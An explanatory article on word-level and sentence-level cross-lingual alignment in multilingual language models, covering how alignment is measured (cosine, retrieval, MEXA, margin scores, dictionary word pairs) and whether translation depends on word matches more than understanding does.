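# Word-level and sentence-level alignment across languages inside multilingual language models, and what each has to do with translation and understanding

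## Word matches and sentence matches across languages

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that handles text in many languages. It turns every piece of text into lists of numbers, and texts that mean the same in two languages can end up with similar lists. Researchers call the degree to which this happens *cross-lingual alignment*. Alignment is useful because models have much more text to learn from in some languages than in others. A model that represents Swahili much as it represents English can apply some of what it learned in English to Swahili, which is called cross-lingual transfer.

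Alignment can occur between single words, so that the French "rapide" gets numbers close to those of "fast", and between whole sentences. A model may have much of one kind and little of the other, and the two may support different abilities.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The English sentence "The fast train is late" translates into French as "Le train rapide est en retard". Together they form a very small *parallel text*, which is the same sentences in two or more languages, translated by people. Even this simple pair does not match word for word, because French puts "rapide" after the noun and uses two words, "en retard", for "late".

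Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into *tokens*, which come from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Common words usually get a token each, while rarer words are split into several. For example, the French word "retard" ("delay") might become "ret" and "ard". Researchers who study whole words recombine these pieces, usually by averaging the numbers that represent them.

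Each token starts as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which the model looks up in a table. This list is the same in every context, so "fast" starts with the same numbers in "a fast train" and "the fast before Easter", although French uses "rapide" for the train and "jeûne" for the religious fast. Each layer in the model then updates every token's list with information from other tokens in the text. A token's list at a given layer is its *hidden state*. mBERT, an early multilingual model with twelve layers, produces thirteen representations of every word, one from the table and one after each layer (Gaschi, Plesse and colleagues, 2022, *Multilingual Transformer Encoders*). How close "fast" is to "rapide" therefore depends on the layer at which they are compared.

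The numbers in a hidden state can serve as the coordinates of a point. Two hidden states are "close", or similar, if their points lie near each other or in the same direction from the origin. Several formulas measure this similarity, and they do not always give the same result.

### Encoders and decoders

The studies use two families of model. One is the *encoder*, and XLM-R is the usual example. An encoder processes the whole sentence at once, so each token's hidden state can include information from words on both sides of it. XLM-R was trained to fill in randomly hidden words in web text from 100 languages, with no parallel text. It does not generate text, so to use it for a task, researchers add a small classifier, called a head, on top of the last layer and train it on labelled examples, often in English only.

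Llama, Qwen and Gemma are *decoders*, models that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token's hidden state in a decoder can draw only on that token and the ones before it, which makes it awkward to compare words with the same meaning across languages. In the English "fast train", the adjective comes before the noun, so the hidden state of "fast" contains nothing about a train. In the French "train rapide", the noun comes first, so the hidden state of "rapide" can include it. Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole sentence, so many studies of decoders give later tokens more weight or use only the last one.

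An encoder cannot translate on its own, so evidence about translation comes mostly from decoders or encoder-decoder systems, while much of the older work on understanding used encoders such as XLM-R. In their survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) point out that it is clear where alignment should help in an encoder, because the head sits at the end of the stack, but that this is not clear in a decoder. A decoder has to turn a meaning into words in a particular language somewhere along its layers, and if its representations of French and English are too similar, it may reply in the wrong language.

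### Two levels, and two degrees of strictness

Hämmerl and colleagues define cross-lingual alignment as the meaningful similarity of representations across languages, for both words and sentences. In machine translation, "alignment" often means marking which word in a sentence corresponds to which word in its translation, and in work on chatbots it means getting a model to behave as people want.

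*Word-level alignment* compares the hidden states of single words or tokens with those of their translations. *Sentence-level alignment* compares one vector (a list of numbers) for a whole sentence with one vector for its translation. A model does not supply this sentence vector directly, so researchers build it by combining the hidden states of the sentence's tokens, a step called *pooling*. Both comparisons can use the same hidden states. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, ran parallel sentences through separate English and French models and kept the hidden states from every layer. For the sentence level, they averaged all the tokens in a sentence, in one version giving later tokens more weight. For the word level, they averaged only the tokens inside each word and used a word-matching tool to pair the French words with the English ones.

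Gaschi and colleagues explain why good sentence alignment does not guarantee good word alignment. Suppose every token of "The fast train is late" and of its French translation encoded only the gist of the sentence. The average hidden states of the two sentences would match almost perfectly. But the hidden state of "fast" would be no nearer to that of "rapide" than to that of "retard", because it would contain nothing specific to speed.

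A model can also align words well but sentences poorly. If each word had the same hidden state as its translation, regardless of context, so that "fast" matched "rapide" and "late" matched "en retard", word-level alignment would be perfect. But averaging those states over a sentence would give "The fast train is late" and "The late train is fast" the same vector, so the French translation of one would be equally close to both.

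Hämmerl and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong alignment, and the distinction applies at either level. *Weak alignment* requires that, among all the candidates in the other language, the nearest to an item be its translation. Write u for "fast", v for "rapide" and s for whatever measure of similarity the researcher has chosen. The condition is then

s(u, v) > s(u, v′) for every other French word v′ in the test.

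*Strong alignment* adds a demand about the item's own language: the translation must also be nearer than unrelated items there. In symbols,

s(u, v) > s(u, u′) for every other English word u′ in the test.

A model's score is the share of pairs that pass. Gaschi and colleagues illustrate the difference between the weak and strong tests with "fast", "slow" and "cucumber" and their French counterparts "rapide", "lent" and "concombre". If "fast" has a similarity of 0.7 to "rapide", 0.5 to "lent" and 0.1 to "concombre", it passes the weak test because "rapide" is the closest French word. If its similarity to the English word "slow" is 0.8, it fails the strong test because "slow" is closer than "rapide". This failure would not be surprising, since "fast" and "slow" appear in similar English sentences. A search engine with documents in both languages would then rank an irrelevant English page above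 the French page that answers the query.

As worded, the strong condition requires a word's translation to be its nearest neighbour in either language, but the formula checks only the English words. If "fast" were closer to "lent" than to "rapide", and closer to both than to "slow", the pair "fast" and "rapide" would satisfy the formula but fail the weak test. A strong score is therefore safest to read alongside the weak score for the same model.

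The survey also describes a second view of alignment, in which two languages are aligned for a task if a head trained on the task in English can extract the patterns it needs from French. For example, a head that sorts sentences by topic may rely on a few directions in the hidden state that relate to trains and journeys, and give little weight to others that mark the text as French. It could then classify an English sentence and a French one as travel even if their full vectors were quite far apart. Hämmerl and colleagues argue that strong alignment is enough for this kind of transfer but not necessary.

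### What counts as translation

Most of the translation tests use FLORES-200, a collection of parallel text. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced it, describes 3,001 sentences from English-language Wikimedia projects, about a third each from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage. The sentences average around 20 words, according to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), which covers an earlier edition. Professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, translated them into more than 200 languages. Separate reviewers scored the translations for quality, and a language entered the collection once its score was above 90 per cent. Every version was translated from English, so a French sentence and its Swahili counterpart are both translations of the same English sentence rather than of each other.

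The quality varies. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had one native speaker in each of four languages check the first 50 sentences of the current edition. The original papers did not explain how to calculate the 90 per cent, so Taguchi and colleagues devised their own formula, under which Japanese scored 76 and Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar, scored 40. The Jinghpaw reader found only one sentence without an error. Under a milder formula, which counts errors relative to the number of words, only Asante Twi scored above 90. The check was small, but it is reason enough to be wary of fine differences between scores in less-resourced languages. Taguchi and colleagues also showed that a fake "translation" containing only the names from the English sentence, plus filler, earns some credit.

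In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) ran the test in what is now the typical way. They gave decoders from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families five sentences with their translations and then a sixth sentence to translate, in every direction among 44 languages. They left out instructions because English ones would have brought English into every pair.

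Two scores are commonly used to judge the output. *chrF* splits the model's translation and the human reference into sequences of up to six characters and measures how much the two sets overlap. It gives more weight to including the reference's sequences than to avoiding extra ones. The version that Al Ali and colleagues use also counts matching words and word pairs. chrF needs no training and works in any script, but it penalises good paraphrases. "Le train rapide a du retard" is good French for "The fast train is late", but it would lose points against a reference that uses "est en retard". The score also depends on the writing system. One Qwen model averaged 46.0 for translations into Italian and 19.5 for translations into Chinese. Al Ali and colleagues attribute low Chinese scores to the script, in which each character carries more information than a letter. Comparisons are therefore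 safest among translations into the same language.

*COMET* is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It uses the source sentence, the model's output and the reference to predict how people would rate the output. It can give credit to a paraphrase of the reference. But its usual versions are built on XLM-R, so it is itself a multilingual model and is weaker in languages that XLM-R handles poorly.

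### What counts as understanding

In this literature, "understanding" means performance on tests in which the model chooses an answer or a label instead of writing a translation. Two of the standard tests reuse text from FLORES. *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has 900 multiple-choice questions on 488 FLORES passages. People translated the questions, so the same reading test exists in 122 language variants. One passage is about insects, which fly to escape enemies and to find food and mates, and most of which can fold back their wings to fit into small hiding places. The question is what folding the wings increases. Food, mates and flight all appear in the passage, but the correct answer is hiding places. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and a simple classifier that used only which words occurred, not their order, scored 28.

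SIB-200 (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an easier test, in which a model classifies sentences by topic. Four English speakers labelled sentences from FLORES, and the dataset contains 1,004 of them under seven topics such as travel, health and politics. Each label also applies to the sentence's translations in 204 other languages and dialects. The labellers agreed only moderately. They split evenly between science and health on a sentence about the heart pumping blood, for example, so even an excellent model will get some labels wrong.

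The overlap with FLORES lets a researcher have a model translate and classify the same sentence, so differences between the tasks can't be due to differences in the text. But, as Al Ali and colleagues acknowledge, if the alignment scores come from the same kind of text as the tests, the two may appear more closely linked than they would on other text.

The other two tests, XNLI and XCOPA, use different material. In XNLI (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), the model must say whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" implies "You can leave". The test covers 15 languages, including French. Translation appears to have had little effect on the labels, since bilingual annotators recovered the original label for 85 per cent of a sample in English and 83 per cent in French. XCOPA (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) tests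 reasoning about cause and effect. In one example, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model must decide whether she then poured milk in the bowl or lost her appetite. XCOPA covers 11 languages, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, and French is not one of them.

### The claim

In all four of these tests, the possible answers are fixed in advance. Even when Al Ali and colleagues had decoders answer Belebele by writing out an option, the words of that option were already in the prompt. But to translate, a model has to produce words that don't appear in the source sentence. To write "rapide", it must use information from "fast", several tokens back. A decoder's *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) use that name for the heads that map tokens of the source sentence to tokens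 of the translation.

This suggests that multilingual models need word-level alignment to translate well but not to understand. A model that fails to match words with their translations would translate badly, but it could still classify a foreign sentence or answer questions about it, as long as it represents the whole sentence much as it would represent the translation.

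## What it would mean for translation to need word matches and understanding not to

The claim that translation "depends on word correspondences" can mean three things. The tokeniser may split words in both languages into pieces that can be paired, the hidden states of translated words may lie close together, or the model may have a mechanism that links each word it writes to the word it is translating. A model can have any of these without the others, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the rest.

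### Vocabulary, hidden states or mechanism

The most literal reading is that words match through their tokens in the vocabulary. If "fast" and "rapide" are one token each, they pair one to one, but "late" has to pair with "en", "ret" and "ard". *Beyond Literal Token Overlap* (2025) calls this property token alignability and distinguishes it from two languages sharing the same tokens. A language's share of the vocabulary affects alignability because a tokeniser with few entries for a language cuts its words into small fragments.

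*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) varied each language's share of the vocabulary. Its bilingual models were trained on up to 30 billion tokens, with vocabularies of 64,000 entries shared by as few as two languages or as many as 419. Languages with more entries were generally better aligned in the lower layers, and the advantage appeared within the first two to five billion tokens. There were exceptions, such as Chinese, whose alignment fell when the number of languages sharing the vocabulary went from five to two. The alignment score compared whole parallel sentences, so the vocabulary affects more than word matching.

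The hidden-state reading concerns word-level alignment as the previous section defined it. *Mismatching-Aware Unsupervised Translation Quality Estimation For Low-Resource Languages* (2022) describes using this alignment to judge a translation without a human reference. The method matches each source token to the most similar token in the translation and treats high similarity as a sign of a good translation. It goes wrong when the model places "fast" nearer to "retard" than to "rapide", because the score is then based on a wrong match.

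The mechanism reading concerns what the model does while it writes. When a decoder has produced "Le train" and must use "fast" to continue, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current token and a list called a key from each earlier token. It then takes most of its information from the token whose key best fits the query. The query comes from "train", because the model has not yet written "rapide" and so has no hidden state for it. The head also transforms hidden states before comparing them, so it can link words whose hidden states are far apart. In principle, a model could therefore translate word by word with poor word-level alignment, or have excellent word-level alignment that no head uses.

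Measuring how close "fast" is to "rapide" therefore gives evidence about the hidden-state reading, while switching off attention heads gives evidence about the mechanism reading.

### Why the claim is plausible, and why it may be wrong

Suppose a news report says that a Dr Okafor gave 12 patients the drug metformin. A translation has to include the surname, the number and the drug. A model that held only the gist could still classify the sentence as being about health, but it might translate it as "a doctor treated some people". Names, numbers and technical terms usually have one exact counterpart in the other language, and a model can't work them out from the gist.

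Warren Weaver made a similar point in *Translation* (1949), a memorandum that proposed using computers to translate. He thought that even word-for-word substitution might produce useful, if inelegant, versions of technical papers. In mathematics, he wrote, a word has very nearly one meaning.

He also explained where substitution fails. A newspaper correspondent had worked out that a machine translating the Hebrew of the 23rd Psalm word by word would begin "Lord my shepherd no I will lack". Every word has a match, but the order is wrong. Idioms are worse because they may have no word matches at all. The French for "it's raining cats and dogs" is "il pleut des cordes", literally "it's raining ropes", which has no words for cats or dogs.

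Ambiguous words pose a different problem. Weaver's example is "fast", which can mean rapid or motionless. He imagined reading a page through a mask with a hole one word wide, where the reader cannot tell which meaning applies. If the hole is widened to show enough neighbouring words, the meaning becomes clear. Choosing the right match for "fast" therefore requires some understanding of the sentence. This is a serious objection to the vocabulary reading but a weaker one to the hidden-state reading, because hidden states take in context.

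Translation also requires different skills in each direction. Someone translating from a language they are learning into their native one finds the reading hard and the writing easy, and something similar may be true of models. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model further on Xhosa, a South African language it handled poorly. They trained one version on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations and another only on unpaired text, 80 per cent of it Xhosa and the rest English, French and German. They scored translation from Xhosa into English with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an output shares with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose from 16.84 to 24.88 with paired sentences and to 24.81 with unpaired text. For a smaller model, TinyAya, unpaired text produced 73 per cent of the gain from paired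 text.

A model that can already write English may improve its translation into English mostly by learning to read the other language, which looks a lot like understanding. But the result does not rule out word matches. Training on unpaired Xhosa text could have moved Xhosa words closer to their English counterparts, and the models may have learned to link words across languages from parallel text in their original training. Brinton and colleagues make no claim about what that training had to contain.

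Understanding depends on words too, which weakens the other half of the claim. If a model misses the negation in the French version of XNLI's "You don't have to stay there", it will choose the wrong label. But a model can know what a French word means without representing it like its English translation. It could learn the meaning of "retard" (delay) from French text alone and answer questions about French passages correctly with no alignment. Alignment matters more when a classifier learns from English examples and then has to work on French ones. The claim about understanding is therefore most plausible for topic classification and least plausible for tests in which a single word decides the answer.

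### The same argument about people and about older machines

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether bilingual people translate through links between words or through meaning. In the *word association model*, a word in the second language is linked to its translation in the first, and people reach its meaning only through that translation. In the *concept mediation model*, the words of both languages are linked directly to meanings and not to each other. Kroll and Tokowicz, in *Models of Bilingual Representation and Processing*, describe how Potter and colleagues compared the two models in 1984. People must recognise what a picture shows to name it, and naming it takes 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than reading a word aloud. If people translated into their second language through word links alone, they should translate a word faster than they name a picture in that language, by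 about the same margin. The two tasks took about equally long, even for less fluent speakers. Later experiments with beginners, however, found that translation was faster.

Kroll and Stewart combined the two models in their 1994 Revised Hierarchical Model, in which strong word links run from the second language to the first, while translation in the opposite direction goes through meaning. They had Dutch speakers of English translate words from mixed lists and from lists of a single kind, such as fruits. Grouping the words by meaning slowed translation into English but did not affect translation into Dutch. *Transfer Between Picture Naming and Translation*, from 1995, reports a similar asymmetry. People who had already named a picture of something were faster at translating the word for it into their second language, but not into their first.

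Other experiments do not fit the Revised Hierarchical Model. *Forward and Backward Word Translation by Bilinguals* (1994) reports that meaning also affects translation into the first language. Brysbaert and Duyck (2010), in *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model*, argued that second-language words have stronger links to their meanings than the model allows, and that direct links between translations would probably interfere with recognising words. They had concluded in 2004 that people go through meaning even to translate number words, where a word-link account should be most likely to hold. Kroll, Van Hell and colleagues (2010), in *The Revised Hierarchical Model*, accepted that the model needed revision but defended its main concern, how new words become attached to meanings as a learner improves. Dijkstra, Wahl and colleagues (2018), in *Multilink*, built a computer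 simulation that draws on both sides.

The experiments measure how quickly people translate single words, so they can provide hypotheses about language models but not evidence about them. The most useful hypothesis is that the route from a word to its translation can vary. Kroll and Tokowicz describe evidence that the route changes with fluency and may differ from word to word for the same person, with common words going through meaning in both directions of translation.

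Designers of early translation software faced the same choice. According to Hutchins (1984), nearly all systems until the late 1960s used the *direct* approach, in which engineers designed every detail for one pair of languages, usually Russian and English. Tucker (1984) describes the *transfer* approach that improved on it. A transfer system analyses the source sentence into an internal representation, converts the words and structure into those of the target language, and generates the translation. It still needs a dictionary for each pair. An *interlingual* system instead converts the source into a representation that belongs to no particular language, and generates the target from that. Ten languages need 90 direct systems, one for each ordered pair, but only 20 interlingual programs, one to analyse and one to generate each language. Weaver had illustrated the idea with people in tall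 towers who shout to one another with little success until they go down to a shared basement. He called this common ground "the real but as yet undiscovered universal language".

Brinton and colleagues propose that language models have such a basement, and that they translate by reading a sentence into features that are not specific to any language or task and then writing from those features. If so, a model's ability in each language should predict how well it translates between them, with nothing left over for the particular pair. They tested this on 18 languages with a line of the form

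BLEU = β₀ + β_S × (ability in the source language) + β_T × (ability in the target language).

The measure of ability was GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test available in many languages. The line accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in BLEU for a Llama model and 51 per cent for Aya, another multilingual decoder. Adding the product of the two abilities improved the fit by 0.2 percentage points for Llama and not at all for Aya.

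That product is a poor stand-in for word-level alignment, which might be high between Spanish and Portuguese and low between Spanish and Hindi even if the model is equally able in all three. In a more informative analysis, Brinton and colleagues gave each language one score as a source and one as a target, calculated from the translations themselves. These scores explained 93 per cent of the variation for Llama and 88 per cent for Aya. Little of the variation can therefore come from effects peculiar to a pair, but word matches could still explain much of it if a language with a lot of training text has well-aligned words in every pair it belongs to. Brinton and colleagues expect models to use a mixture of mechanisms, and they cite earlier work that found components specific to translating words.

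### Four predictions

Suppose a researcher has three numbers for each of many language pairs: a word-level alignment score W, a sentence-level alignment score S, and the model's score on some task. The researcher can fit

task score = a + b × W + c × S,

in which b is the change in the task score that goes with one more unit of word-level alignment among pairs with the same sentence-level alignment. If translation depends on word matches, then *b should be clearly positive when the task is translation*. Holding S fixed is necessary because W and S tend to rise together. A model usually aligns both the words and the sentences of French better than those of Jinghpaw, simply because it has seen far more French.

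Measured sentence-level alignment depends on the choice of sentence vector. Gaschi and colleagues mention two studies of mBERT that reached opposite conclusions. One averaged the token vectors and found the languages aligned. The other used the hidden state of a special token at the start of each text and concluded that mBERT had no common representation. Two languages could therefore have equal sentence-level alignment by one method and unequal alignment by the other.

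The corresponding prediction for understanding is that b is close to zero. This is harder to establish, since b can also come out near zero if W is measured noisily or the study covers few languages. A convincing result would have to rule out an effect as large as the one on translation.

If translation needs word matches and understanding does not, damaging the links between words should harm translation but not understanding. Strengthening or weakening sentence-level alignment should move understanding scores in the same direction. Changing one kind of alignment alone is difficult, because training that aligns sentences can also align their words.

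Even if translation needs word-level alignment, it may need sentence-level alignment too. A system that translates from a single sentence vector would show how well a model can translate without separate word states to attend to.

### Dissociations, and the problem of difficulty

Psychologists call it a *single dissociation* when damage impairs one ability and leaves another intact. In a *double dissociation*, a different kind of damage also produces the opposite pattern. In the standard example in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

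Double dissociations are more informative because they exclude the possibility that both abilities depend on one common resource. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. Suppose that translation and understanding both depend on a single quantity p, such as the general quality of the model, and that neither score ever falls when p rises. Suppose also that damage A leaves translation worse than damage B does, but leaves understanding better. Then p would have to be lower after A than after B to explain the translation scores, and higher to explain the understanding scores. This is a contradiction, so a single p cannot explain the results.

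Two abilities can dissociate in both directions without having separate machinery. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long line of work in which double dissociations arise in networks whose functions are spread across the whole system. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduces a double dissociation between memory for words and memory for positions with a model that has no separate stores for the two.

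If translation needs word matches and understanding does not, disrupting word-level alignment should impair translation but not understanding. The claim predicts only this single dissociation, because it allows translation to depend on sentence-level alignment too. Such a result could have a simpler explanation. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* notes that in brain stimulation, one task may appear unaffected merely because it is less sensitive or because the affected process is harder to measure.

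Output length alone can make the same damage to a model lower translation scores more than understanding scores. Suppose the damage lowers the model's chance of making any single decision correctly from 0.98 to 0.93. On a test that needs one decision, such as choosing an answer, accuracy falls by five points. A translation of twenty tokens needs twenty decisions, and if they are independent and all must be right, the chance of success falls from 0.98²⁰, about 0.67, to 0.93²⁰, about 0.23, a drop of more than 40 points. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the damaged component was specialized for translation.

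Real scores exaggerate less, because chrF and COMET give credit for partly correct output. But a decoder reads its own earlier tokens, so one wrong word can lead to others. Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage when scores are near the maximum. Brinton and colleagues found that their models scored this high in many languages on MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They therefore also recorded how much more probable the model rated the correct sentence, a margin that can shrink before any answer changes.

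As one control, researchers can damage the same number of randomly chosen components in the same layers to measure how much any damage of that size lowers performance. They can also have the model copy a sentence in its original language, which requires an output about as long as a translation but no change of language. Or they can ask the model to choose the correct translation from two candidates, which reduces translation to a single decision. If damage to word links ruins that choice but leaves Belebele scores unchanged, output length cannot explain the difference.

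## How the two kinds of alignment are measured

To test whether b is clearly positive, a researcher needs values for W and S. Most ways of computing them start by measuring how similar two vectors are, and the simplest similarity measure is misleading on its own.

### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

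The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Averaging the cosine over all the translation pairs in a test seems a natural way to score alignment.

Cosine similarity can mislead because a model's hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction, which researchers call *anisotropy*. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a cosine of .98, although their second coordinates are opposite. Subtract their average, (10, 0), and the cosine becomes −1. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports the average cosine between random pairs of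 hidden states in 21 decoders. At the layers where each model's languages overlapped most, this average ranged from .86 to .99. A cosine of .9 between a sentence and its translation may therefore be no higher than the cosine between two unrelated sentences.

The typical cosine also varies by language. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) compared English sentences with their translations and with unrelated sentences in 116 languages. Languages with a high average cosine for translations also had a high average for unrelated sentences, with a correlation of .92 in one Gemma model and .91 in one Llama model. A high raw cosine therefore mostly shows that the language's sentences in general lie near English. Hämmerl and colleagues advise adjusting similarities for the average cosine in the space.

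mBERT gives an extreme case because it puts the same special token at the start of every text. Before the first layer, that token has the same vector in every sentence. The cosine between the token's vectors for any sentence and its translation is therefore exactly 1, but Gaschi and colleagues found a retrieval score of zero because every other sentence is just as close.

Anisotropy can also distort more elaborate scores. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, two directions accounted for 98 per cent of the variation among hidden states. Holmström and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell which of ten languages a token came from. It did no better than chance when given only these main directions, but was right at least 96 per cent of the time when given the remaining ones. Anyone relying on a score that kept only the main directions would therefore wrongly conclude that the model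 no longer distinguished the languages. Holmström and colleagues recommend publishing every alignment score with the average cosine of random pairs and the number of directions that account for 98 per cent of the variation.

### Retrieval, MEXA and margins

Retrieval scores avoid much of the problem by ranking candidates instead of averaging cosines. Suppose a model gives the following cosines (invented here) for three English sentences and their French translations, with the true pairs on the diagonal.

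| | Le train est en retard | Le bus est en retard | Le bus était en retard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train is late | .92 | .90 | .88 |
| The bus is late | .85 | .91 | .89 |
| The bus was late | .86 | .93 | .90 |

The mean cosine of the true pairs is .91, only slightly higher than the .885 mean of the wrong pairs. Searching from English to French finds the right translation for two of the three sentences. It fails on "The bus was late", which is closest to the French for "The bus is late".

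MEXA, the score that Kargaran and colleagues introduced, is stricter. A pair counts only if its cosine is the largest in both its row and its column, so that each sentence is the other's nearest neighbour. If c(i, j) is the cosine between English sentence i and French sentence j, and there are n pairs, then

MEXA = (number of i for which c(i, i) > c(i, j) and c(i, i) > c(j, i) for every j ≠ i) / n.

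Only the train sentence passes. The cosine between "The bus is late" and its French translation, .91, is the largest in its row, but the French sentence is closer to "The bus was late", at .93. MEXA is therefore 1/3, even though the mean cosine is .91.

The score of 1/3 is weak evidence of alignment because it comes from only three sentences. With n sentences, each pair is compared with 2n − 2 other cells, so in a table of random numbers it passes with probability 1/(2n − 1), which is 1/5 here. Kargaran and colleagues use about 100 sentences, which lowers the probability to about 1/199. They calculate that a random table would reach a score of .05 only 16 times in 100,000.

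The French sentence "Le bus est en retard" has high cosines with all three English sentences. Researchers call such a vector a *hub*. A hub is the nearest neighbour of many items that it does not translate, and anisotropy may make hubs more common. *Margin-based* scores correct for this by measuring how far a pair's cosine exceeds what is normal for those two sentences. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, define the normal level as follows. They take the average cosine of sentence x with its k nearest neighbours in the other language, do the same for y, and average the two results:

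m(x, y) = ½ × (mean cosine of x with its k nearest neighbours + mean cosine of y with its k nearest neighbours).

The *distance* version of the score is cos(x, y) − m(x, y), and the *ratio* version is cos(x, y) / m(x, y). In the table, with k = 2, the wrong match for "The bus was late" has a normal level of .9175 and a distance score of .0125. The right match has a normal level of .905 and a distance score of −.005. The wrong match still scores higher, but the gap is .0175, down from .03 with cosine alone.

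Artetxe and Schwenk, who looked for translations in large collections of mostly unrelated sentences, give an example of why the normal level matters. A French sentence listing tea, rice, silk and other products had four English neighbours with cosines between .808 and .818. All four were about farming, but none was a translation. Another French sentence had its correct translation at .737 and nothing else above .499. Any fixed cutoff that kept the correct pair would also have kept the false ones. On a standard English–German test, the ratio version raised F1 from 77.0 to 94.8. F1 combines the share of retrieved pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are retrieved.

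Retrieval accuracy with these similarities is known as *xSIM*. The plain version, "abs", uses the cosine alone. Published margin scores may not be comparable, because the formula in Al Ali and colleagues uses neighbours in each sentence's own language, while the original formula uses neighbours in the other language. CSLS, a common choice for word retrieval, is twice the distance score.

Holmström and colleagues favour a different neighbour-based score, Interlingual Local Overlap, which measures the extent to which tokens' five nearest neighbours come from other languages. It requires no parallel text. But the neighbours need not be translations, so the score could be high even if no word matched its translation.

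### Word pairs from a dictionary

To score word-level alignment, researchers need to know which words in their test data translate each other, but parallel text matches only sentences. They traditionally find the word pairs with a *statistical aligner*, a program that learns from many sentence pairs which words tend to appear in each other's translations. If the French "rapide" appears mostly where the English has "fast", the program links the two.

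Gaschi and colleagues found that FastAlign, a widely used aligner, makes too many mistakes to be used for measuring a model's word alignment. Only 71.3 per cent of its English–German pairs, 80.0 per cent of its English–French pairs and 71.8 per cent of its Romanian–English pairs were correct. Wrong pairs match unrelated words, which lowers the measured alignment even if the model aligns true translations perfectly. An earlier study that used FastAlign concluded that mBERT aligned words poorly, because its similarities for linked words overlapped heavily with those for random words. Gaschi and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to FastAlign's errors.

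Their alternative uses a bilingual dictionary. They look up each word's possible translations, search for them in the parallel sentence, and keep the pair only if there is exactly one candidate. For example, "fast" pairs with "rapide" if "rapide" is the only dictionary translation of "fast" in the French sentence. The resulting pairs were correct 90.1 per cent of the time for English–German, 95.2 for English–French and 94.5 for Romanian–English.

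From 10,000 English–German sentence pairs, the dictionary gave 50,590 word pairs, while FastAlign gave 190,665. The dictionary leaves out words it doesn't list, words whose translation is a phrase, and many words that occur twice. The score therefore describes the words that are easiest to match, which limits what it can show about translation, where idioms and rare terms matter too.

Gaschi and colleagues then ran the full sentences through each model, sampled 5,000 pairs of distinct words and calculated the weak and strong scores at every layer. Their baseline was FastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, using vectors that other researchers had already aligned across languages. They also scored sentences, representing each by the average of its token vectors. The table gives the percentage of items that passed, using mBERT's best layer in each case.

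| | German–English | Russian–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText, words, weak | 86.8 | 77.9 | 55.4 |
| FastText, words, strong | 42.6 | 23.8 | 10.4 |
| FastText, sentences, weak | 53.3 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| mBERT, words, weak | 94.1 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| mBERT, words, strong | 90.3 | 59.1 | 67.9 |
| mBERT, sentences, weak | 90.1 | 82.1 | 88.1 |

mBERT had never trained on parallel text, yet it beat vectors that researchers had aligned on purpose. Its lead was far larger on the strong test. FastText usually placed a word nearer to some other word in the same language than to its translation.

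The wrong matches were often close in meaning. For the German "Seen" ("lakes"), the nearest English word was "fjords", and for "Kapitel" ("chapter") it was "paragraph". Names were also difficult. For example, "Bligh" was matched to "Blimp".

In another test, Gaschi and colleagues replaced both words of each German–English pair with the token that marks a hidden word. Accuracy fell by only around 15 points for most models. The models could match the position of a hidden word to the position of its hidden translation using only the surrounding sentence. A good word-level score therefore partly measures how well a model aligns contexts. This seriously complicates any experiment that tries to separate W from S, and a run with the words hidden would show how large the effect is.

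### Word links within a sentence pair

Hidden states can also be used to find the word links themselves. A researcher runs both sentences through a model and calculates the similarity of every English word to every French word. In the simplest procedure, two words are linked if each is the other's most similar word. *SimAlign* (2020) uses similarities of this kind and needs no parallel text for training. For English and German, its F1 was five points higher than that of eflomal, a statistical aligner trained on 100,000 sentence pairs.

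To score the links, researchers compare them with links that people have marked by hand. The annotators class some links as sure and others as merely possible. If A is the set of links from the model, S the sure links and P the possible ones, with every sure link also in P, then the *alignment error rate* is

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|),

where the bars count the links in a set and ∩ means the links that two sets share. Say that the annotators mark five sure links between "The fast train is late" and "Le train rapide est en retard", including "late" with "retard", and class "late" with "en" as possible. A model that gets the other four right but links "late" to "en" has four sure links and five possible ones. Its error rate is 1 − (4 + 5) / (5 + 5) = .1.

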